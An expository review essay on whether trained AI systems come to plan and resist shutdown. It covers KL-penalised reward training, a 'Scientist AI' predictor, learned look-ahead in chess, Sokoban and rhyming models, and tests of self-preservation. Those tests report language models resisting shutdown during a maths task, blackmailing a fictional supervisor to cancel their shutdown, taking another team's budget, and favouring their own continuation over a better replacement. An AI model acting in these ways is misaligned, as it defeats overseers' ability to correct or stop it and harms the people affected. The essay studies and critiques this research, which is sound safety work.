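Developers more often change the imitator itself, by training it further with rewards. To stop it from drifting too far, they can penalise it for becoming different from the original. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

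KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original imitator produces output y, and π(y) is the probability after the new training. If the imitator covers the switch once in 1,000 shifts and the new policy always covers it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

The training then aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this as the common objective behind training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check, though the algorithms in use only approximate it. The best possible policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

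π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

Training multiplies the probability of each of the imitator's habits by a factor that grows with its reward, R(y). At p = 0.5, covering the switch earns 1.5 more points on average than leaving it alone. The robot that covered its switch in 0.1% of shifts before training does so in about 0.45% afterward if β = 1, and in about 64% if β = 0.2. If the imitator had never covered the switch, training would not make it start, however large the reward.

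That last property may not help, although it seems reassuring because there are many things a trusted person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, whose title is the principle behind the penalty. Developers do not have the trusted person to compare with, only a model of that person. A careful model cannot give zero probability to everything the person would never do, because it hasn't seen enough to rule it all out. A policy can therefore be infinitely far from the person even when it is very close to the model.

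The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to those that need shorter programs. For any such explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then switches to predicting a strategy that earns almost the highest possible reward. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, this second explanation starts with 1/2^20 of the original's weight, or about one millionth. Past data cannot change this ratio, because the two explanations differ only after the event. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then follow the strategy for the rest of its life, for a total penalty of roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats.

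More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that could serve as a trigger, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model. A copy of the model played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small program rated the student's replies. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

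The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once both sides were silent, staying silent added very little divergence. With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time.

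A budget of 10 nats is enough to make the model always do something it would otherwise do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that a teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations. If they are right, the reward reinforced a habit that was already more common in the model than in the people it imitated.

The experiment shows that rewards can pull an imitator towards simple, unhuman behaviour under a fairly tight limit, but a teacher that stays silent is very different from one that resists shutdown. The experiment does not test whether the strategies that earn the most reward are generally simple, which the theorem requires, or whether they involve gaining power. It also used only a handful of runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat agent because it earned much less reward than the others.

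### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base for the penalty, which they summarize as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability goes to asking for help.

Suppose the robot meets a new switch by the door, and three plausible models of the worker give her a 0%, 1% and 20% chance of covering it. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so it never covers the switch, leaves it alone 80% of the time, and calls the supervisor the other 20%. If one of the models is correct, the imitator is no more likely than the worker to take any action except calling the supervisor. A policy held close to the imitator is then held at least as close to the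 worker, and it will never cover the switch if she never would.

The imitator should need help less often over time, but a person has to be available in the meantime. Staying close to human behaviour also gives up some of what a superhuman system might achieve. The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so the researchers could not test it. A group of ordinary models might stand in for the set of explanations, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

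### Predicting without imitating

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote that paper, has since worked on a system that does not imitate people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. Among other uses, it could help researchers build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a formal case for its safety.

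They think that training on human writing plausibly copies human drives, including self-preservation, and that training on people's approval makes this worse. Cohen is one of them, and this view is compatible with his earlier paper with Hutter, since a system could copy people's wish to survive without being likely to wipe them out. But it is much less reassuring about imitation than the earlier paper.

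Suppose the training text contains the sentence "I can't let them switch me off." A base model learns to produce such sentences where a person would. The Scientist AI pipeline would instead record who wrote the sentence and when, and leave open whether it is true. The Predictor, which answers questions, learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given all the records. It therefore learns to explain the desires expressed in the text and isn't trained to act them out.

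The other main requirement is that training must ignore the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can forecast what would happen if someone acted on its answer, but developers must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on those effects. This requirement is meant to address the worry that a system trained for accuracy would try to make the world easier to predict. If the data are fixed before training starts, changing the world does not increase the system's reward.

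Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They consider harms that would take many coordinated false answers to cause, and group possible Predictors by how well they score in training. The chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million, but nobody has measured either number. The researchers argue that R is small because coordinated deception is rare among random Predictors, and that C is small because training never rewards the harm. Most of the disagreement is likely to be about how large R and C are.

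The paper acknowledges several gaps. It gives requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. A network might hold beliefs it cannot express as statements, so a hidden planner remains conceivable. The proof does not cover honest mistakes, people who misuse the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact.

It also does not cover agents that people build around the Predictor. A program that uses the Predictor to forecast the result of each action, then picks the action with the best result, has all the parts of a planner. Bengio and colleagues want any such program to be ordinary code that people can inspect. They also want the Predictor to serve as a guardrail that blocks an action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. In the warehouse, a supervisor could then read the comparison of 9 with 7.5, and the guardrail could stop the robot from covering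 its switch, provided that someone had listed this as a harm.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the Predictor a similar supervisory role, for example when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. It adds independent checks and operational controls so that it does not rely on the Predictor alone.

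## Whether networks come to plan without being built to

Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators assumes that imitation learning produces an imitator and not a planner. If training a capable network tends to produce a planner whatever the training is for, the distinction between the two matters much less. In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) called this possibility the convergent rationality thesis. It says that as AI systems become more capable, they become more "rational", meaning that they choose actions for their consequences. He thought the thesis was probably behind many disagreements about AI risk. He also thought that Omohundro's argument assumes a system that is already rational to some degree, which a program trained to label pictures might never be.

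Suppose a network sorts photographs of parcels into damaged and intact, but some are so blurred that even perfect judgement would get only 95% of them all right. If someone replaced the test photographs with pictures of intact parcels, the network could score 100% by always answering "intact". A planner whose goal was accuracy would have a reason to make that swap. Krueger wrote that, in his experience, ordinary classifiers don't pursue such solutions even when they can. A strong version of his thesis predicts that a classifier eventually would, given enough capacity and pressure from training.

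Krueger suspected that this strong version was wrong. Engineers can build a system that considers only its next step, or give it a fixed and flawed model of its environment, so rationality looks largely like a design choice. He expected imperfectly rational systems to improve themselves sometimes, but perhaps only up to a limit. He was more persuaded by the narrower claim that the simplest solution to a complex enough task is a planning process inside the network.

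However, systems sometimes develop abilities that their designs left out. A commenter on the post pointed to a simulated robot from OpenAI whose network had no memory. OpenAI believed that the robot sometimes used its arms to store information.

Rohin Shah replied that we should expect goal-directed systems mainly because people will build them, since nobody knows another way to get AI systems to do what we want. Google Maps shows that a program can be useful without being goal-directed. Krueger agreed that people's incentives were the larger source of risk but wanted to keep the two claims separate. An agreement not to build planners would address Shah's concern, but it would not address the risk of building one unintentionally. Another commenter, Abram Demski, argued that it should take much less evidence to raise this concern than to dismiss it, and that even a 1% chance of the thesis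 being true would affect strategy.

### A memory that learns to plan

Paul Christiano describes how a planner might arise by accident in Arbital's *Optimization and goals*. He imagines a program that should take whatever action its user would approve of at that moment, without considering long-term consequences. It has two parts, A and S:

action = A(sₜ)  and  sₜ₊₁ = S(sₜ, xₜ)

Here sₜ is the program's memory at step t, and xₜ is what it observes then. A chooses an action based on the current memory, and S updates the memory. The user scores individual actions, and training adjusts A and S to raise the total score. A cannot consider consequences because it only matches a memory to an action.

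S has a harder job because the memory is too small to hold everything, and what is worth keeping depends on what will come up later. To do its job well, S has to predict which facts the program will need and give up some immediate benefit to keep them, which is a limited kind of planning. This planning comes from managing a memory rather than from the people the system copies, as in the Rational Subroutine Argument. An imitator with a limited memory might therefore develop it even if its demonstrator never planned.

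During training, S can't influence what the program observes, because the observations come from actions that earlier versions took. Once the program is in use, its memory affects its actions, which affect what it sees next. Suppose the warehouse robot will need a shelf number ten times later but is likely to forget it. If S stores a false memory that the supervisor asked for the number to be written on the wall, A will write it there. If each approved action earns one point, the robot might lose three points while writing and gain ten later. Christiano extends this to a false memory that the user asked for a second AI devoted to raising the program's score, though he calls that example facetious.

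Training never rewarded the false memory, so the argument works only if S has learned a general method for predicting scores and applies it to a relationship that first appears after release. Fixed habits about what to remember could also do well in training, but would not lead to the writing on the wall. Christiano expects such habits to give way to rational choice as the training data grow, but he doesn't know whether this would happen before or after the program reached human-level performance.

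The possible remedies have drawbacks. Developers could train S to be useful only for the next step, but S might then lose information the program needs later. They could have people approve each change to the memory, but then engineers would have to work out how the system should store its knowledge.

### What competence requires

Christiano's program becomes dangerous only if it can predict what its actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step tasks must have learned a world model. The proof makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training, so it covers a sufficiently competent imitator as well as a planner.

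It assumes that the world has finitely many states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. It also assumes that each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

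Richens and colleagues recover the world model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does, without looking inside it. Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door, and each push opens it with an unknown probability P. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a blue button and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than k times in 50 pushes. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. If it switches from red to blue when k reaches 35, we can infer that P is about 35/50, or 0.7. Setting similar goals for every action in every state gives an approximate model of the whole world.

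The theorem limits the error in each estimated probability, P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When P is 0.5, an agent that performs perfectly on goals with 51 subgoals reveals P to within 0.1. With 201 subgoals, the margin falls to 0.05. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate on goals with 201 subgoals still reveals P to within 0.1. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to achieve long goals even occasionally. But an agent that only has to get the right result with its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

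Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training could handle longer goals, and the recovered models became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that can't see the whole state of the world, a case the original proof didn't cover.

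Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The same probabilities could be recovered from a large enough table of correct actions, even though the table doesn't predict anything.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a competent agent can predict what happens when someone switches it off. Shutdown may be rare, and the estimate for a rare event can be badly wrong in relative terms. More basically, the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot that someone has switched off for good can't get back to work, so the proof doesn't cover a world with permanent shutdown.

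### Looking ahead in chess

To find out whether a network uses a model to choose, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can train a simple program called a probe to read a future move from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not be using it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

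Ruoss and colleagues did neither with the chess network that learned Stockfish's evaluations, so their only evidence is how well it plays. The network has 270 million parameters and was trained on 15.3 billion evaluations. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have solved most of them from memory. But it was weaker than the version of Stockfish that produced the evaluations, with a rating of 2299 against Stockfish's 2711 in a tournament between programs.

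Erik Jenner and colleagues looked inside a Leela chess network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network had learned to copy the results of searches by an earlier Leela program, so it was imitating a planner. They selected 22,500 difficult puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. They then looked for signs of the third move in the solution, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies. A probe identified this move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

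They then replaced the activations for one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position. When that square was the destination of the third move, the average effect was large enough to reduce the probability of the network playing the right first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed in the altered position, the largest effect would have reduced it only to about 37%. The network was therefore using information about a move it had not yet reached.

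Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives, as a planner must. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

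Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. By changing its activations, they found largely parallel pathways that led to different candidate moves. In one position where White could checkmate immediately with the queen, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mistake to too much weight on defence.

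A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same network as Jenner's team and worked out which move it would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first partway through the calculation but not at the end. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, and interfering with the look-ahead still made the correct move less likely. But most of the solutions required giving up a piece, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers weakened the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

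Carlsmith's requirement that a system act on its plan in the case at hand therefore excludes some instances in which a network contains a planner. A researcher who found a planner inside a network and assumed that it determined the network's moves would have predicted the wrong move in all of these puzzles.

### Plans for pushing boxes

The Leela networks had a planner to copy, but the network studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) learned from results alone. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network's designers gave it no explicit world model or search procedure, though it does several rounds of internal calculation before each move.

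Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the character would step onto it again and from which direction, and whether the character would push a box off the square and which way. Together, the probes' outputs mapped the routes for the rest of the level. The network seemed to extend these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, it first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one.

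To test whether the routes controlled the network's behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed its activations to represent that it would never use the short route and would set off along the long one. In 200 levels the two routes were for the character, and in another 200 they were for a box. When the researchers changed the network's last layer, the character took the long route in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the second. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

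The network's plans also improved when the researchers made the character stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to calculate. Extra time would not obviously improve a set of fixed reactions. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which it seemed to revise them.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also learned by reinforcement. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. Researchers can see here that a network uses a learned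 model to build a plan, which the theorem about world models could not show.

These results show that a network can plan without its designers building in a planner. They are less informative about how often this happens. Sokoban strongly rewards planning, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku could nevertheless choose the end of a line before writing the rest of it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the experiment. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended with "rabbit". The researchers found a representation of the planned word inside the model.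 When they changed it, both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

Hanna and Ameisen define a model as planning a word if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to choose earlier words that fit it. A probe that predicts the later word is not enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead but doesn't need to plan.

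Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue a sentence about someone who handles financial records. The correct article was "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the representation of the planned word made the models less likely to use "an" correctly, and strengthening it helped even mid-sized models that usually failed.

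That is planning only a word ahead. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often represented a rhyme early. But Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the rhyme shaped the words leading up to it. The main experiments also used models that had been trained to follow instructions after learning to predict text, so they don't show how much planning comes from imitation alone.

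A model can also store a rhyme without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models of various sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the break between the two lines, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its attempts. The other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, almost never did. They still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they needed it.

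The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the plausible range is 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also measured only whether the rhyme changed, so their test doesn't cover Hanna and Ameisen's second condition. They report that *What's the plan?* (2026), using a different kind of intervention, found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters also rely on the last word of the first line.

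The open models that researchers have tested therefore don't typically plan as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. But these models are probably much smaller than today's leading commercial ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that signs of planning generally increase with size, as did Ma and Rui, so it would be rash to infer that larger models don't plan their lines either.

### What the plans were about

The Leela network can look seven moves ahead but, like other chess programs, has no way to represent its own shutdown. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban network planned routes for the boxes even on boards where the character that pushes them was missing. A warehouse robot that planned like this could work out a route for every parcel without predicting that switching it off would leave parcels undelivered.

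A language model has at least been trained on text about shutdown, and a language agent can plan further ahead by writing out its plans. But choosing the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the rest of the line doesn't require the model to connect that text with its own operation, or to prefer one outcome for itself over another.

The methods from the Sokoban study could in principle test for this connection. Researchers would look for activations that represent the chance of being switched off, change them, and see whether the system became more or less likely to protect itself. In the warehouse, they would lower the robot's internal estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.1 while leaving the real switch and the supervisor unchanged. A robot that covered the switch because it predicted losing deliveries would then leave the switch uncovered. The studies of chess, Sokoban and rhyme did not include such a test.

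## Tests of self-preservation in language models

In most tests of self-preservation in language models, researchers change the instructions or the situation, without altering the model's activations, and record what the model does. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises an early example, in which Perez and colleagues used questionnaires. They found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown.

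Suppose a model is working through a list of problems, learns that it is about to be switched off, and interferes with the shutdown. It may have reasoned that it can't solve the remaining problems once it is off, which is the explanation the convergence argument gives. It may instead be imitating the many stories in its training text in which an AI refuses to be switched off. Or, if its user told it to solve the problems and also to allow a shutdown, it may have misread those instructions and wrongly concluded that the problems mattered more.

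Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the test.

| Change to the test | If the model reasons from its task | If it repeats stories | If it misreads instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the work is finished | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops |
| The instructions plainly put shutdown first | Resistance stops if the model gives them enough weight | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops |
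| Resisting no longer helps the work, but the wording is the same | Resistance stops | Resistance may continue | No change |
| A dramatic setting becomes a routine one | No change if resisting helps as much as before | Resistance falls | No change |
| The training text has fewer stories about misbehaving AI | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change |

The explanations can also combine. A model might get the idea of resisting from a story and then work out for itself how to do it.

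### A shutdown halfway through a maths test

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Palisade Research, 2025) reports the best-known test, which Thorstad examines in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Palisade gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would run a script to switch it off. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

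An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. When they wrote that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

Thorstad points out that the problem was largely limited to one of 13 models, in a single task where resisting did no significant harm. He thinks the results for most of the other models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the runs with a clear instruction, but three of the most capable models resisted almost every time when the instruction was missing.

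Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* looked for the cause with a similar test. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, since they counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. A run in which the model looked through some files before allowing the shutdown did not count as compliant.

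| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| They warn that a shutdown message may appear and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| They put shutdown before everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| They also tell the model that a newer one will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

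OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs for each. When Gemini failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that it was unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than an innate survival drive. It did not claim that its wording would work in other settings. Even in the setting it tested, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. It also did not test Grok 4, the model on which Palisade's clearer instructions had worked least well.

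One commenter argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence all along. On this view, they recognised that avoiding shutdown would help with their task but did not think this justified overriding an explicit instruction. Another participant replied that a model that is trying to finish its current task differs from one that training has made inclined to preserve itself in general. He thought the results gave no evidence of the general inclination. The first commenter rejected the distinction because a convergent goal is just one that helps with many particular tasks.

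The result from the version with shutdown after the task is good evidence against a strong desire to stay on for its own sake. But the convergence argument also predicts this result, because shutdown can't stop a planner from completing a task it has already finished.

The effect of clearer instructions is harder to interpret. Suppose the warehouse supervisor announces a penalty of 3 points for covering the switch. At p = 0.5, the penalty lowers the value of covering it from 9 to 6, below the 7.5 for leaving it alone, so the robot stops covering it. It stops because the penalty changed what it was trying to achieve, not because it had misread its earlier instructions. To separate task reasoning from misreading, researchers need to keep the rules fixed and vary how useful it is to break them.

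### Shortcuts in office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied usefulness and permission separately. They gave ten models seven routine computer tasks, such as preserving the results of a long calculation before a cost-control system stopped it. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut. Some shortcuts interfered with a planned shutdown, and others involved taking resources, such as another team's budget. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, making 1,680 runs. Programs scored the runs by checking what had changed on the computer, but the researchers settled two cases by hand.

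The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while the other eight models together did so in 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each.

The most useful comparison is between two versions in which the rules permitted the shortcut. The models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it did not. Misreading the rules can't easily explain this difference, because the permission was the same in both versions. We would expect the difference if the models were choosing the shortcut for what it achieved.

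The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the approved procedure worked. Making the rules vague raised this to 14. The largest rise, to 37, came when the rules still forbade the shortcut but the approved procedure could no longer complete the task. Neither describing the task as critical nor adding existential language made a difference. This counts against the idea that dramatic wording is enough to make a model act out a story.

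Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the records of all 86 runs, with help from a language model. They judged that the model had taken the shortcut to complete its task in 83 runs. In 74 of those, it had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant rules. Ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation for most of these cases, although opening a document doesn't show that a model understood it.

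The models responded very differently to the same obstacle. When safe measures left a budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

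These results are stronger evidence for task reasoning than the maths test, but they don't prove that the models plan. Office workers also cut corners more often when it helps, so a good imitator of office workers would do the same. Changing what an action achieves, as in the test for agency in *Discovering Agents*, can reveal a fixed habit, but it is much less effective at detecting an imitator that has seen people respond to many such changes.

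Most of the shortcuts also had little to do with the model's own survival. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases: one about a budget, one about a software release during maintenance, and one about a computer due to be taken out of service. Because the tasks were short and no real person lost anything, the 5.1% rate is not an estimate of how often models break rules at work.

### Blackmail, actors and assigned roles

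In one scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude had access to a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic tested 16 models and varied the reasons they might have for resisting. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no goal that conflicted with the company's. Explicit instructions not to cause harm did not reliably prevent blackmail. Without a conflict of goals, a planner might still resist if it expected its replacement to do the work less well, and a model continuing a familiar plot might resist whatever it expected of its replacement.

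*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the study as weak evidence of self-preservation. The models sometimes justified their actions by citing their value to the company rather than any interest of their own. The scenarios also made a harmful action the only way to protect the model's goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given. Because each scenario was a sudden crisis, the study could not detect quieter forms of self-preservation, such as concealing an ability or acting early to prevent a later shutdown.

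In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of unwanted goals) more broadly. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which relied heavily on striking anecdotes. Enthusiasm for those attempts faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that his trainers had been unknowingly prompting him.

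Summerfield and colleagues argue that work on scheming makes similar mistakes. It often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in terms of human beliefs and desires. For tests that give a model conflicting instructions, they suggest a harmless control in which researchers tell the model to recommend one dessert, then inform it that another is better. Nobody would consider it dangerous for a model to waver between desserts, but the conflict has the same structure as one between finishing a task and shutting down. If models waver about as often in both cases, resistance to shutdown needs no special explanation.

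This criticism is strongest against studies that report only how often a model did something alarming. It applies less to *Instrumental Choices*, which came later and compares versions that differ in one respect. Summerfield and colleagues think the possibility of scheming is serious enough to deserve better experiments.

They also compare a language model to an actor. An actor can play a gangster convincingly and improvise new scenes, but this doesn't show that he would hurt anyone off stage. Similarly, a model that plays a cornered AI in a fictional company may behave differently when answering customers' questions.

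Comparing a language model to an actor gives a good reason not to infer a lasting desire to survive from a single scenario. The comparison is less reassuring about harm, because an actor knows that the gun is a prop, while a language agent with a real email account can send a real threat even if it is only playing a part. The risk then depends on how often ordinary use puts the model in a situation that calls for that part.

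An assigned role can affect a model's judgement even in a routine decision. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an installed AI system with one that had slightly better test scores on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted a decision as self-preservation if the model kept the installed system when playing that system but chose the replacement when playing the replacement.

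Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 77.7% for a non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, 61.3% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. When playing the installed system, models often brought up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when playing the replacement.

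A model that chose at random would score 25%. Random choice can't explain most of the results, because it would produce the opposite pattern just as often, and that pattern was extremely rare. But a model that always argued for whichever system it was assigned would score 100%, even if it didn't care which system survived. The test therefore shows that many models favour the side they are assigned, which is not quite the same as wanting to stay in operation.

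Longer reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8% with little reasoning and 37.9% with a lot. Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% without reasoning and 41.6% with it. If the models favoured themselves because they had worked out that survival was useful, more reasoning might be expected to strengthen the bias. The drop fits better with the idea that the models take their assigned side by default and partly correct for this when they examine the numbers.

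### Changing the stories a model reads

Researchers can test whether stories about AI affect a model's behaviour by changing its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

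The researchers then asked what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations. Each question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, that would help with many goals. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these situations but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
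|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because a model could do well on the covered situations by remembering similar documents. Removing discussion of AI nearly halved the rate in that column, and adding good examples reduced it much further. This is direct evidence that the text about AI a model is trained on affects how it expects an AI to behave.

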